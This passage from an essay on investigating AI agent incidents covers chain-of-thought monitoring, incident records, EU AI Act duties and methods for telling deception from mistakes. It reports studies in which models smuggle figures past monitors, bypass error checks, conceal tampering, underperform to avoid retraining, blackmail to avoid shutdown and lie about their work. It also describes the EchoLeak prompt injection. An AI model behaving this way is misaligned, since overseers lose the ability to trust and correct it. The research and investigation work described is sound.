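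It then gave another model the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had really solved the problem. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well with simple clues, which the chains of thought often didn't mention. Presumably a chain of thought looks odd when it reaches the right answer to a very hard problem without solving it, even if it doesn't mention the clue.

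Those rates are more useful to an investigator than to a person at an approval prompt. If one run in 100 used a clue, then in 10,000 runs the detector would catch 99 of the 100 cases and raise about 376 false alarms. An investigator choosing which transcripts to read closely could manage that many alarms, but a person who had to stop work at each one would soon ignore them. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get models to rely on the clues, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

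METR's larger argument is that serious misbehaviour, such as planning sabotage, is complicated enough that a model will need to write out its reasoning. The argument gets weaker as models learn to do more without writing. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without a chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter and more often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

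A model can be easier to monitor without being more open. In one of the same tests, both models smuggled confidential figures out in a document. A monitor given only their actions caught Astra more often, because Astra usually hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol hid them more cleverly.

A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it should need. Li and colleagues had models look for security holes in computer code, then gave a jury of three other models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one that it missed, a model claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, could make a program reserve too little memory for copying the text. The claim was wrong because the functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at the same character.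 All three models on the jury accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it.

### What each job requires

Suppose a model finds the answer to a hard math problem in a leaked answer key, then writes a valid proof that the answer is right. Its chain of thought contains the proof but doesn't mention the key. Someone who needs the result can check the proof and accept it, because the leak doesn't make any step less valid. Li and colleagues similarly note that their jury's task, comparing an analysis with a reference answer, didn't depend on whether the reasoning was faithful.

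An investigator might read the same transcript to find out why the model did so well on an examination. The proof is still valid, but it is the wrong explanation for the result, because the model got its answer from a leaked key. An investigator who accepts the proof as the explanation will conclude that the model can solve such problems, and will leave the key available to the next model. So an explanation can consist entirely of true statements and justify accepting the answer, yet fail to reconstruct how the model reached it.

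A reconstruction has to be causally faithful, but it doesn't need a faithful chain of thought, because the investigator can use other evidence too. The investigator could find the key in a log of the files the model opened, or remove the key and run the model again. In September, the developer found the junctions using the script and its log, without any help from the model's reasoning. An investigator may still get ideas about what to test from a chain of thought, even a misleading one.

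Whether a model's written reasoning reports the causes of its answer matters most when other evidence is insufficient. The September log, for example, couldn't show whether the model had thought about links. A chain of thought that discussed links would be good evidence that it had, but one that never mentioned them would be only weak evidence that it hadn't, because the hint tests show that things can influence a model's output without appearing in its reasoning.

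An argument helps the person deciding only if they actually check it. If they only feel that they have checked it, as Li and colleagues' jury arguably did, an argument that looks valid is no better than a persuasive one.

### When the decider cannot check the grounds

Many proposals offer no proof to check. Imagine a doctor who must choose between two diagnoses and thinks the first is 60% likely. An AI system that hasn't heard her opinion picks the right diagnosis 80% of the time. If it independently agrees with her, the probability that she is right rises to

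(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 86%

But suppose she tells the system what she thinks, and half of the time it just repeats her view. Its agreement then raises the probability only to 69%. If it always repeats her view, the probability stays at 60%, however good its medical argument sounds. She can't verify the diagnosis from the argument, so to decide how much to rely on the advice, she needs to know something about what caused it.

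Motives can matter for a similar reason when a check is partial. Suppose an agent changes 100 files, introducing faults in five, and a developer always reads the same 20. If the faults are honest mistakes scattered at random, the developer has a 68% chance of finding at least one. If the agent wanted the faults to survive and knew which files the developer reads, the chance is zero. A complete check would make the agent's motives irrelevant to this decision, as a proof does.

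The exception is therefore real, but narrower than a general need for causal faithfulness. The doctor needs to know whether her opinion swayed the advice, and the developer needs to know whether the agent was trying to get faults past the review. Neither needs a full account of how the output was produced. Monitorability would be enough if the reasoning revealed these particular facts.

A model's written reasoning often doesn't report the biases that affected its answer. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts from eight models and score how far each answer had been tailored to the user's preferences. Given one answer that followed a preference and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it also read the chain of thought raised this rate by one to two percentage points when the preference was in the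 user's message, but did not clearly improve it when the preference came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained two to three points from the chain of thought in every condition. A busy doctor reading the same reasoning has little reason to expect it to help them detect bias any better.

Asking models for more candour doesn't reliably help. Gema and colleagues also instructed the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and state how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the difference in reporting between preferences from tools and preferences from users in seven of the 15 models, but widened it in four. In four of those seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the models left more of the tailoring to users' messages unreported.

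More simply, the doctor can ask for the diagnosis before giving her opinion, or ask again in a new conversation that leaves her opinion out. If the advice changes, her opinion may well have been the reason, though she would need to repeat the test several times to rule out chance. This is a small counterfactual test, in which one feature of the situation is changed and the model is run again. She is likely to learn more about her opinion's influence from it than from the written reasoning. The test only works for influences she has thought of. She may overlook, for example, that an assistant that has read her emails could have picked up her opinion there.

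The developer can't remove a hidden motive from the prompt in the same way. METR's results suggest that a monitor would often notice a plan that the agent had to write out, but OpenAI found that Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when instructed to. A developer who can't rule out a bad motive can still ask the agent for smaller changes and read all of them.

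## What must be recorded, and what the law requires before and after a decision

An investigator can check a model's reasoning against other evidence only if that evidence still exists, and most of it has to be saved before anyone knows there will be an accident. The developer in September was lucky that the script had left the junctions in place, because they still showed where each link led.

### Three groups of causes

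Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start with the causes an investigator may want to test and work back to the records each test needs. They borrow the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from one person's mistake back to the organisation's habits. They sort the causes into three groups:

- *System factors* stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects the model to its user and tools.
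- *Contextual factors* belong to the occasion, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a web page with false information.
- *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent handles the task. It may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice wrongly. Ezell and colleagues mean visible flaws in behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks as people do.

The possible explanations of the September script fit this scheme well. If the model never took links into account, it made an error of observation. If it expected the delete command to stop at a junction, it misunderstood the command. If it wrote a check that fails on Windows, it executed a sensible plan badly. The 614 links were a contextual factor in all three cases. There may also have been a system factor, such as training data with too few examples of junctions, but nobody could confirm that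 from the developer's log.

Even good records may not explain why a model behaved as it did. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively. OpenAI had full access to the model and its training records, but concluded only that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone "may have played a part" when combined.

### The records and the questions they answer

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
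|---|---|
| The user's request, the system prompt and everything else the model read | What were the instructions, and what information did the model have? |
| Exact model version, with a log of changes | Did a recent update introduce the problem? |
| Sampling settings | Can anyone repeat the run? |
| Chain of thought | Which causes are worth testing? |
| Tool calls and their results | What did the agent do, and what came back? |
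| Scaffolding logs | Did the code around the model lose or alter anything? |
| State of the files before and after | What did the action change? |
| Approvals, including standing rules | Who allowed the action? |
| What the approver saw | Could they have recognised the danger? |

Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of the accident, but they have the least evidence. Of the records Ezell and colleagues list, only the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and details such as timestamps provide direct evidence of these errors. The reasoning is the most informative of these records, but the hint tests showed that it can leave out a lot.

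Without such records, outsiders could only partly explain EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. From the public reports, Ezell and colleagues could identify the malicious email as a contextual factor and the failure to filter it as a system factor. They couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to find out.

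Their list focuses on the agent and its tools, so the last two rows of the table need another source. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, add organisational context, including changes made after release, documented safeguards and how people approve actions. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, goes further. It asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, what the clinician saw, the confidence score and the model version.

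A log that contains only the word "approved" is not enough to judge a decision afterwards. If a developer approves `python3 setup.py`, an investigator needs to know what `setup.py` contained at that moment and whether the prompt displayed it. The developer may have been careless if the prompt did display the contents, but otherwise the prompt needs repair, and telling developers to be more careful would achieve little.

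### Why a full transcript may not allow a rerun

Investigators often want to run the model again, to see whether it repeats the action or to carry out a counterfactual test. A transcript helps with this but may not be enough, partly because chance affects what a model writes. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score *s*, and the software then draws one at random. The probability of drawing token *i* is

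*P*(*i*) = exp(*s*<sub>*i*</sub> / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*j*</sub> / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. A low temperature makes the highest-scoring token nearly certain, and a high one gives the others more of a chance. The seed is the number that starts the random draws, so the same seed should produce the same sequence. In practice even that can fail, because servers process many requests together and tiny rounding differences can change which token wins. One different token early on can lead to a different script.

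Suppose the September model writes a dangerous script in one attempt out of 50. Ten reruns would produce only safe scripts 82% of the time, and an investigator would need about 150 reruns to have a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous script. Ten safe scripts are therefore weak evidence that the model was not at fault.

The model may also no longer be available, because companies retire old models and update current ones, sometimes under the same name. After that, only a company that has kept the old weights and scaffolding can repeat the run, and testing the successor shows only how the successor behaves. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators secure access to the same version in the same software environment.

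Outside services also make it harder to rerun the agent. A web page may have changed since the accident, and investigators won't want the agent to repeat a real payment. The usual substitute is a simulated tool result, in which software returns the recorded answer instead of contacting the service. This works as long as the agent makes the same calls as before. If it makes a new call, there is no recorded answer, so the investigator or another model has to invent one.

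Output that a simulator makes up can determine the result of a rerun. Suppose the September agent, on a rerun, lists the mirror's contents with a command it didn't use the first time. The real disk would have shown the links, but a simulator that has only the transcript might return ordinary folders. The agent would then write an unsafe script that it might never have written if it had seen the real listing. A snapshot of the disk avoids this because the agent can run real commands on a sealed copy.

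Simulated results are useful for studying what a model does with given information, but they aren't evidence of what a command does to a real disk. A model may also behave differently if it detects that the results are artificial.

### Privacy and trade secrets against retention

A transcript that explains an accident may also contain medical questions, passwords or a company's unreleased code. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers "zero data retention", under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. If an agent harms such a customer, the model's maker may have no transcript to examine.

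A 30-day limit is also short because harm can take time to surface. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A rejected job applicant may take months to suspect that software was involved. But keeping everything for years would create a store of private data that could leak, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that replacing names with codes doesn't remove the danger.

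Ezell and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies keep complete logs for a limited period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. The period would be longer for agents that do riskier work, such as handling users' money. Incident reports would include a redacted version of the logs, and investigators could ask for the rest. This seems about right, since a company can restrict access to a stored transcript but can't recover one it has deleted. However, the proposal depends on someone noticing the harm before the initial period ends.

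Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for deleting records. System prompts, scaffolding and weights can be valuable, but a company can let investigators examine them on its own premises or through a restricted connection. Fear of liability may be harder to overcome. Ezell and colleagues note that legal uncertainty discourages organisations from documenting incidents fully, since a thorough log can be used as evidence against its owner.

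### The dates in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is products, or parts of products, that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (Annex I). The second is systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services (Annex III). A coding agent that tidies a developer's own files would normally fall into neither group, so these duties probably wouldn't have applied to the September deletion even if they had been in force.

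In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the logging and oversight duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

The rights and duties that come after a decision are in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so the articles on explanations and incident reports have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the article that defines those systems. According to slides the Council of the EU published while the amendment was still a proposal, no system would count as high-risk in the meantime. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, likewise give the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting.

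| Duty or right | When it matters | Whom it mainly serves | In practice, from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Before and during the decision | The person deciding | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Recorded during use, read afterwards | The investigator | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | After the decision | The person affected | December 2027 |
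| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | After the harm | The investigator | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Information about automated decisions (data protection law) | After the decision | The person affected | Already in force |

Older systems get further relief. A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

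### Duties to the person deciding

Article 14 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the Act's name for the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

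The article mentions interpretation tools but doesn't require an explanation with every output or specify how many errors an overseer should catch. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people accept more wrong answers, and a provider could still present similar explanations as an aid to interpretation. A provider who took the word "effectively" seriously would test whether overseers reject faulty outputs.

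The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Article 12's list of what these systems' logs must at least contain includes the identity of the people who checked the result, but not what they saw.

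### Duties to the person affected

A person who is refused a loan or a job usually had no part in the decision and sees no prompt. Article 86 will let them ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most Annex III systems when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

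Such an explanation comes too late for the person who made the decision, but it can inform a later choice about whether to challenge the result. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough for an effective challenge. A statement that software contributed to a score, and that the score was too low, would hardly meet that standard.

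The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a related right, and an article from the AlgoSoc research programme suggests that Article 86 may add little in practice. One difference is that the GDPR right concerns automated decisions, while Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output.

The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted the GDPR right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different could be enough, but handing over a complex formula would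 not.

This requires the explanation to be causally faithful, because a plausible account of creditworthiness would not describe what was "actually applied". The explanation doesn't have to be complete, since the customer only needs to know which change would have altered the result. The company can calculate that from a scoring formula, but for a language model it would need a counterfactual test, because the model's written reasons may omit the fact that determined the decision.

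The court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

In 2020, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* as non-binding guidance. The guidance describes six kinds of explanation, covering the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the effects on people. It advises organisations to choose among them according to the setting, including how urgently the person needs to respond. A patient deciding about treatment tomorrow and one complaining about treatment last year may therefore need different explanations of the same output.

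### Duties to the investigator

Under Article 12, high-risk systems must record events automatically. Providers (Article 19) and the organisations that use the systems (Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. For most systems, the Act defines the events to be recorded only by the purpose of recording them, such as revealing risks or helping to monitor the system. A log could meet that definition but be unusable for rerunning an incident because it lacks the chain of thought or the full results of tool calls.

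Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers must report as soon as they find a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider or user becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers may submit an incomplete report first, which is sensible given how long a reconstruction can take.

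This report requires a link between the system and the harm, so "The script deleted the files" would be enough, even if nobody knew why the model had written it. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This gives the evidence some protection from a hasty repair, but the provider doesn't need the authorities' permission.

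The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and accountability among the purposes of reporting. Early warning favours speed, while holding a company accountable requires a well-tested account of what went wrong. A draft of the EU's separate code of practice for general-purpose models came closer to calling for a full reconstruction, including the chain of events and a "root cause analysis". Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what information to use.

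For many systems whose maker also built the underlying model, the reports go to the EU's AI Office. The Office can demand access to these systems and explanations of them, and it can order companies to keep relevant data. It can fine a company up to five years after an infringement ends, but the company may have to keep its logs for only six months. The logs may therefore be deleted before the Office orders the company to keep them.

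California and New York have laws on the most capable AI models that cover some events even if they have caused no harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model using deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. A log can show that a model got around a control, but to decide whether the event is reportable, the developer also has to judge within 15 days whether the model did so by deception or by mistake.

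## How investigators test why a model acted

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, sets out a two-step protocol for telling deception from a mistake. An investigator first reads the chain of thought and lists possible reasons for the action. They then work out what each reason predicts and test those predictions by changing the model's situation and running it again. Nobody can look up the true reason, so the paper relies on agreement between independent experiments.

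Investigators have five main methods, and each fails in its own way.

| Method | What it needs | What it yields | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Transcripts | Possible causes | The real cause may be missing |
| Counterfactual tests | A way to rerun the model in an altered situation | The effect of each change | A change may do more or less than the investigator intended |
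| Questioning | The model, with or without the transcript | The model's stated reasons | Answers depend on the question |
| Resampling | A way to continue the model from any point | The points at which the action became likely | Many reruns, and some causes never appear in the text |
| Reading activations | The model's weights | Concepts active inside the model | Concepts without causal links |

### Mistakes and knowing violations

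Researchers in this field call it a mistake when a system causes harm without realising it, and misalignment when the system knows that an action goes against the user's intent and takes it anyway. The two need different fixes. If the September agent didn't realise that its script would follow links, requiring approval for every mass deletion would probably prevent a repeat. But an agent that wanted the files gone might find a way to delete them that the rule didn't cover.

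An action is often weak evidence of why a model took it, because models can take the same action for different reasons. In one test in *Propensity Inference* (2026), models had to check transcripts of another model's evaluation for cheating, then decide whether its deployment should continue. They misbehaved at a high rate, but many of them had not read all the transcripts, so the rate did not by itself show that they were willing to cover up cheating.

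Bayes' rule shows what better evidence would look like:

odds after = odds before × *P*(evidence | knowing violation) / *P*(evidence | mistake)

Suppose 1% of suspicious deletions are knowing violations and the rest are careless. If a careless model would have deleted the same files, the deletion itself doesn't change the probability of a knowing violation. Suppose also that 30% of knowing violators hide what they did, and that 1% of careless models do something that looks the same. Finding such a cover-up raises the probability of a knowing violation from 1% to 23%. Finding none lowers it only to 0.7%, or to 41% if the investigator had started at 50%.

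In a case from *Model Incrimination*, Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic error check to a software project and then save its work. Old errors in the project made the check fail, and in 13% of runs the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which suggests that it was avoiding effort. When the researchers described the situation and asked what to do, the model never recommended leaving the errors, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the task.

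It is harder to tell whether the model believed it was going against the user's wishes. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it didn't choose the narrower review more often after taking the shortcut. This is weak evidence that it had no such belief, but it may have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice, so *Model Incrimination* reports limited confidence on this point.

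### Reading the reasoning

Aditya and Gerson, who worked on four practice cases, recommend reading many transcripts by hand before running experiments. Their best argument is a case in which DeepSeek R1 concealed tampering. R1 took an easy mathematics test and found a note from an earlier instance of itself. That instance had swapped the hard questions for easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then filled out a form with a question about whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and it answered no in 46.9% of runs.

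In its reasoning, R1 repeatedly wrote that it was the same model as the writer of the note and should act consistently with it, although an objection to weapons would be the obvious explanation for the concealment. When the researchers made the tamperer a whistleblowing employee with the same reason for tampering, concealment fell to 7.4%. R1 expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), which suggests that the difference wasn't due to R1 trusting a note from itself more.

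The chain of thought can also suggest a wrong cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a case in which the small model Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its chain of thought attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs. The hint tests had found similar omissions, but in those tests the researchers had planted the cause, which they had not done here.

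### Changing the situation

Aditya and Gerson found counterfactual tests by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis. In their most detailed case, Kimi K2.5, another Moonshot model, had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. It found a legal review among the company's files and learned from it that the main client, a government security agency, was using the product to track ethnic minorities. The model disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs.

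As a control, the researchers replaced the surveillance material with routine content, and disclosure fell to zero. Then they changed one feature at a time.

| Change | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Client tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Email no longer part of an unsupervised workflow | 51% |
| Review states that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| Review states that the work is lawful | 56% |
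| Disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Company is in Sweden | 59% |
| Several of these factors removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical content (second row) had the largest effect, so Aditya and Gerson conclude that ethical concern was the main cause. They also varied who would receive the email. The model disclosed the surveillance to the company's board in 88% of runs, to a reporter in 29%, to a regulator in 23% and to the company's landlords in 11%. They infer that the model was protecting people who might lose money by not knowing.

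Both findings look right, but ranking the causes is harder than they suggest. Sending the email to landlords instead of investors lowered disclosure by 54 points, while removing the ethical content lowered it by 30. The main cause therefore depends on which changes an investigator tries. It seems to have mattered both that the company was doing something wrong and that the reader had a stake in it. Someone told only about the ethical concern would probably expect this model to alert a regulator, but it usually didn't.

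A strong cause can also hide a weaker one. Moving the company to Sweden made little difference to the disclosure rate at first. But after the researchers removed the ethical and legal triggers and a cue that the company was misrepresenting its client, the same move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

Part of this may be simple arithmetic. Suppose that being in Myanmar leads the model to disclose in a fraction *q* of the runs in which it otherwise wouldn't. If *r* is the rate without that influence, the rate with it is

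*r* + *q* × (1 − *r*)

With *q* at 16.5%, a rate of 3% rises by 16 percentage points, but a rate of 59% rises by only about 7, because fewer runs are left to change. The actual rises were close to these, so the country may have mattered equally in both settings. In a third setting, where the misrepresentation cue was still present, the formula predicts that the rate would rise from 13% to 27%, but it rose only to 18%. The country and the cue may partly substitute for each other as reasons to disclose.

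Testing one factor at a time can miss all this, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) varied 12 features of test situations independently. If each is either present or absent, there are 4,096 combinations. The institute ran many of them and estimated each feature's effect statistically. Six features were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a model that seeks to preserve itself or gain resources. The other six should not matter to such a model.

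A change can also fail to do what the investigator wanted. In another of Aditya and Gerson's cases, DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading that if it scored above 50%, it would be trained to remove the skill instead of being deployed. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to fail, so what looks like self-preservation may have been a misunderstanding. The researchers added a sentence saying the goal was to measure its maximum ability, but it still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. More thorough changes, which made clear that the warning wasn't an instruction, reduced this to 4.2%. The same approach reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero.

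Aditya and Gerson conclude that R1 was confused and that the sentence they added did not clear up the confusion. They are probably right, because two quite different rewrites worked. But an investigator who can dismiss any inconvenient result as a failed change can defend almost any hypothesis. After reading the added sentence, R1 still wrote in one run that it would get half the answers wrong in order to be deployed, which someone else might take as evidence that it wanted deployment. Deciding before each test how to recognise a failed change would help.

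Changing a task to test one cause can also introduce another. When the researchers turned a formal test into a casual guessing game, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated less (56.5% of runs, down from 76.8%) but was more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick. Treating it as a puzzle probably encouraged some cheating, so the formal setting may have had a larger effect than the 20.3-point drop.

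*How to design environments for understanding model motives* draws on more than 20 practice cases and recommends designing cases that rule out ambiguity, conflicting instructions and confusion. Investigators of a real accident can't do this in advance. Anthropic acknowledges that it is still hard to identify the most concerning behaviours by testing before release, so some investigations will begin only after an incident.

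### Questioning the model

In a version of the funding-email case, the model had to justify each change to the email in a note. When it disclosed the surveillance, it cited protecting investors and complying with the law in nearly every note, and ethical concerns in 84%. Yet removing the ethical content had about three times the effect of removing the investors' risk or the legal concern, so ranking the causes by how often the model cited them would have put them in the wrong order.

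The researchers then had the model rank five motives. It most often put human rights first, and investor protection came fourth. They treat the top ranking of human rights as confirmation of the counterfactual tests. But when they asked what about investors had made it disclose, and offered two main answers, it chose protecting investors over holding the company accountable in all 70 runs. Each of the model's answers fits one of the experiments, but the researchers had written the options after seeing experimental results. From the answers alone, they couldn't have told which motive mattered more.

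A model's answers also depend on whether the action is presented as its own. In the guessing game, Kimi K2 Thinking often read the secret number from a file instead of working it out. When asked directly afterwards, it called its solution legitimate in 16 of 20 runs, but it never did so when shown such a run from the outside. In a mock security audit where the questioner claimed to have no logs, it lied in 4 of 20 runs, saying it had used a proper search. An investigator who does have the logs can catch such lies, which is a good reason to question the model about things the logs also show.

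Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model has more information about its own reasons than an outsider does. They trained small models to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter their own behaviour. A different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well.

Asking a model broad questions about its character may work better. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers made harmful by further training, then trained back to normal. The harmful versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original and restored versions did. An investigator could treat such ratings as a sign that something is wrong with a model, but they wouldn't explain why it wrote a particular script.

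### Resampling from inside a transcript

Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite earlier work that treats the randomness of models' decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. Resampling makes use of this randomness. An investigator keeps the transcript up to a chosen sentence, lets the model continue many times from there, and counts how often it takes the action. The effect of sentence *i* is

*P*(action | sentences 1 to *i*) − *P*(action | sentences 1 to *i* − 1)

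Counterfactual tests usually start a new run, so they show how the model behaves in that kind of situation. Resampling keeps part of the original run and can show where that run changed course.

Kimi K2.5, for example, cheated in the guessing game in only 6 of 99 runs. Aditya and Gerson took the opening paragraph of one of those six, which only restated the task and its rules, and let the model continue from there. It cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. They chose this run because it contained cheating, so others may differ. But in this run, cheating was already likely after the opening paragraph, and an investigator who looked only at the passage where the model decided to cheat would have missed that.

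*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a well-known test in which an AI assistant learns that a company executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. Some models threaten to reveal the affair. Their chains of thought include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which appear to state their motive.

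The researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Removing a sentence once isn't enough, because the model may express the same idea a few lines later. They therefore kept resampling until nothing similar appeared, and counted how many attempts this took. Then they compared how often each kind of response occurred without the idea (*p*) and with the original sentence (*q*), using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

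*D* = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p*(*a*) log [ *p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*) ]

Self-preservation sentences were the easiest kind to eliminate, and removing them hardly changed the responses. *D* was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points if there were just two possible responses, each about equally likely. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. An investigator who cited the line about survival as the motive would probably have mistaken a rationalisation for the real reason.

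This result covers only the sentences in the chain of thought, since the threat of shutdown stayed in the prompt throughout. A wish to survive could also influence a model without appearing in its text. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence isn't conclusive. Their prompt also told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed a similar instruction, blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. Resampling sentences in the chain of thought would not have tested the effect of such an instruction, because it was in the prompt.

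DeepSeek R1's concealment also shows that a model's written reasoning may account for only part of an effect. Changing the author of the note lowered concealment by about 40 percentage points. Resampling until R1's reasoning no longer mentioned the author's identity lowered it by only 14 points, from 46.9% to 33.0%. The rest of the effect may not have depended on sentences about the author, or the filter may have missed some of them.

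Writing a new sentence into the chain of thought takes less compute than resampling, but the results are hard to interpret. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail had little effect on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had a much larger effect. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), however, models were choosing moves on a grid, and a single handwritten claim that another move was correct often changed the model's preferred next action. It did so every time the model's confidence had been below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when its confidence had been at least 95%.

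The studies' results probably differ because they measured the sentence's effect at different points. The grid test made the model act immediately, while the blackmail test let it keep reasoning, so it could ignore or correct the sentence. An investigator who wants to know whether a sentence caused an accident should therefore let the run continue until the model acts.

Sometimes no single sentence is decisive. Macar and colleagues ran a gradual version of Zaman and Srivastava's swap, moving a hinted chain of thought into the hint-free prompt one sentence at a time. The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually. Testing every sentence is also slow. At 100 continuations per sentence, a 200-sentence chain of thought would need 20,000, so the method suits investigators who have plenty of time.

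### Reading internal activations

While a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Several tools translate these into words, and an investigator might hope they will reveal the model's real reason for acting when its written reasoning leaves it out. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools. One answers questions about activations, another writes a description of them, and the third breaks them down into labelled features.

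In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript from Google's Gemma 3 27B and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated how likely the change was to alter Gemma's behaviour. Given one change that altered the behaviour and one that didn't, Opus would rank them correctly about 81% of the time, whether it used the transcript alone or had any of the three tools as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure fell from 79% to 65% with the written descriptions.

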